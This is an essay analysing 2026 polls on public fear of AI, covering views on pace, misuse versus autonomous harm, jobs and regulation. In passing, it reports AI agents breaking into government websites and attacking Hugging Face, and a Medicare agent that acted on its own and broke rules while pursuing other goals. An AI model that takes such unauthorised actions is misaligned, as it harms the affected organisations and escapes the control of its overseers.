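The Annenberg survey is best suited to detecting a change because the same 1,241 people answered both times. Their view of AI's effect on the country hardly changed. The large change was in opposition to data centres, and concerns about electricity bills and noise could explain it as much as concerns about AI. The share who had not used AI in the past month also rose, from 16% to 21%. That is slightly more than chance would explain, but the second wave took place during the summer holidays, when students have less use for a chatbot.

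None of these series includes a poll clearly taken after the incidents. Until Annenberg or Pew Research Center asks again, nobody can say whether the incidents made Americans more afraid. Even then, the cause would be hard to isolate, because during the same weeks heads of AI companies called for a slowdown and Donald Trump rejected one.

### Sixty-three per cent and sixty-four per cent

In February, 63% of Americans said that AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In October, 64% told AP-NORC that it was developing too fast. Because different organisations ran the two polls, the similar figures do not establish that the incidents made no difference to public opinion.

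But the two organisations' questions and samples probably differ too much to compare their results, with or without the respondents who were not sure. Those respondents made up 16% of Pew's sample, while AP-NORC's three answers (too fast, about right, too slow) add up to 99%. Among Pew's respondents with an opinion, 75% (63 out of 84) thought AI was advancing too quickly. AP-NORC's 64% would then be a fall of eleven points in the months when agents were breaking into government websites.

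The wording of a question can affect how many people say that AI is advancing too fast (YouGov, 2026). In a poll of 9 to 11 May, 71% said so. Three weeks later, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents said so in reply to a similar question. The overall figure must therefore have been lower than 71%, although little had happened in between to reassure people.

Headlines can also make a fear seem new when a survey has only just started asking about it. Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* announced that AI had entered Americans' ten greatest fears for the first time, citing Chapman University's yearly survey. The article explains that 2026 was the first year the survey asked specifically about AI. About 52% of respondents were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm the political process, making this the third most common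 fear. Corrupt government officials ranked first, at 61%.

There is less evidence from outside the United States. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found in April that 41% of the British public were afraid of AI and 48% would rather avoid it. This was the first wave of a new series, so it can only serve as a baseline for later waves.

In Australia, a JWS Research survey in August, before the Medicare breach became public, found that 44% saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity. Information Age's *Australians may love genAI, but we don't trust it* describes a government privacy survey, released in May, in which 4% considered AI companies trustworthy. Yet 10.5 million Australians use ChatGPT. Because trust was already so low, usage figures might be a better measure of whether the breach changed anything in Australia.

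### Acting alone or in someone's hands

CBS News found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and even more worry that people will use the models to harm others. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, ranks the two worries in the same order. In that poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to do harm.

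In Anthropic's survey of late 2025, too, more respondents worried about misuse than about AI "going rogue". Only three of the 20 harms listed worried a majority, and "going rogue" was not one of them. Every harm worried at least a quarter of respondents, so the share worried about "going rogue" must be between 25% and 50%.

Anthropic's interests probably don't explain this result, since CBS News and Quinnipiac University reached the same one without its involvement. Anthropic could also have an interest in either result. As a seller of AI models, it might prefer the public to blame bad customers rather than the product, but it also often warns about models that act against their makers' intentions.

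The order is easy to understand, because fraudsters already use AI to imitate people's voices, whereas few people know of anyone harmed by an AI acting on its own. "People using AI to harm others" is also a very broad category, covering a teenager making fake nude pictures, a terrorist, a foreign army and a health ministry that turns its diagnostic system against journalists. Only the last involves redirection by whoever controls the system. These polls show that Americans fear people using AI more than AI acting on its own, but not whether they are thinking of the government.

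The question about AI acting alone is also ambiguous, because it refers to models that act "to harm people". The Medicare agent acted on its own but wasn't trying to harm anybody, and neither were the agents that attacked Hugging Face, as far as their reasoning shows. They broke rules while pursuing other goals. A respondent who worries about this kind of rule-breaking might hesitate over the question, while one who is thinking of killer robots would say yes at once.

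Wording matters most in poll questions about human extinction. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 33% saw a high risk of extinction from AI. That is less than half of Quinnipiac University's 73%, but the two results are compatible. Someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction would not call the risk high but could still be very concerned, as most people would be about a 5% chance of their plane crashing.

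In the same poll, 73% saw a high risk of "AI hacking secure computer systems", more than for any other risk listed, including job losses (65%). News of the summer's break-ins may have raised the figure, but that's a guess without an earlier answer to the same question. The phrase could mean an agent that breaks in by itself or a criminal using AI, and respondents didn't have to say which they meant.

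### Jobs, and slowing down

In most polls, people worry more about work than about either kind of harm. Job loss was the most common fear in every state in Anthropic's survey. Gallup's 79% and Pew's 71% measure what people expect rather than what they fear, since someone near retirement can expect fewer jobs without worrying about it.

People are also less worried about their own jobs than about jobs in general. In Annenberg's first wave, 29% feared losing work or hours to AI and 41% didn't, while most of the rest weren't working. Among those with a job, about 41% were worried. King's College London found the same worry among 38% of British workers.

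CBS News found that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about its other effects. Expecting to lose a job to AI may make people readier to believe that it will harm them in other ways, but generally pessimistic people would also give both answers. If the first explanation is right, some of the measured fear of AI harming people is fear of unemployment, and better safeguards on agents would do little to reduce that part.

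In October, public concern about control of AI matched concern about work for the first time in these polls. About eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Majorities of both parties considered both control and protecting workers important. The parties differed more on whether AI is developing too fast, which about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said it is.

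AP-NORC let people rate every aim as highly important, so its figure for control doesn't measure what they would give up for it. King's College London asked about a trade-off, and 66% of Britons wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development. Elena Simperl, who directs the university's AI institute, says the public "isn't asking us to slow down on AI" but to do it better. Her view fits the 43% who expect to use AI, but the 66% seem quite willing to accept a slowdown.

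Very few Americans want to stop AI completely. CBS News found that they would rather slow it down, partly because they hope for medical discoveries. In Annenberg's surveys, 57% expect AI to be good for medical research and 16% expect it to be bad. Medical research is the only one of the 13 areas surveyed where optimists outnumber pessimists. For personal privacy and data security, 6% expect a good effect and 69% expect a bad one.

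Most respondents to the CBS News poll also think the United States must develop AI faster than China, so many of them probably want both slower AI development and a US lead over China.

People can want the government to keep AI under control without expecting it to succeed. In a Pew study released in June, 67% of respondents had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI, and 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop it responsibly, according to University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*. In October, about four in ten people told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on AI.
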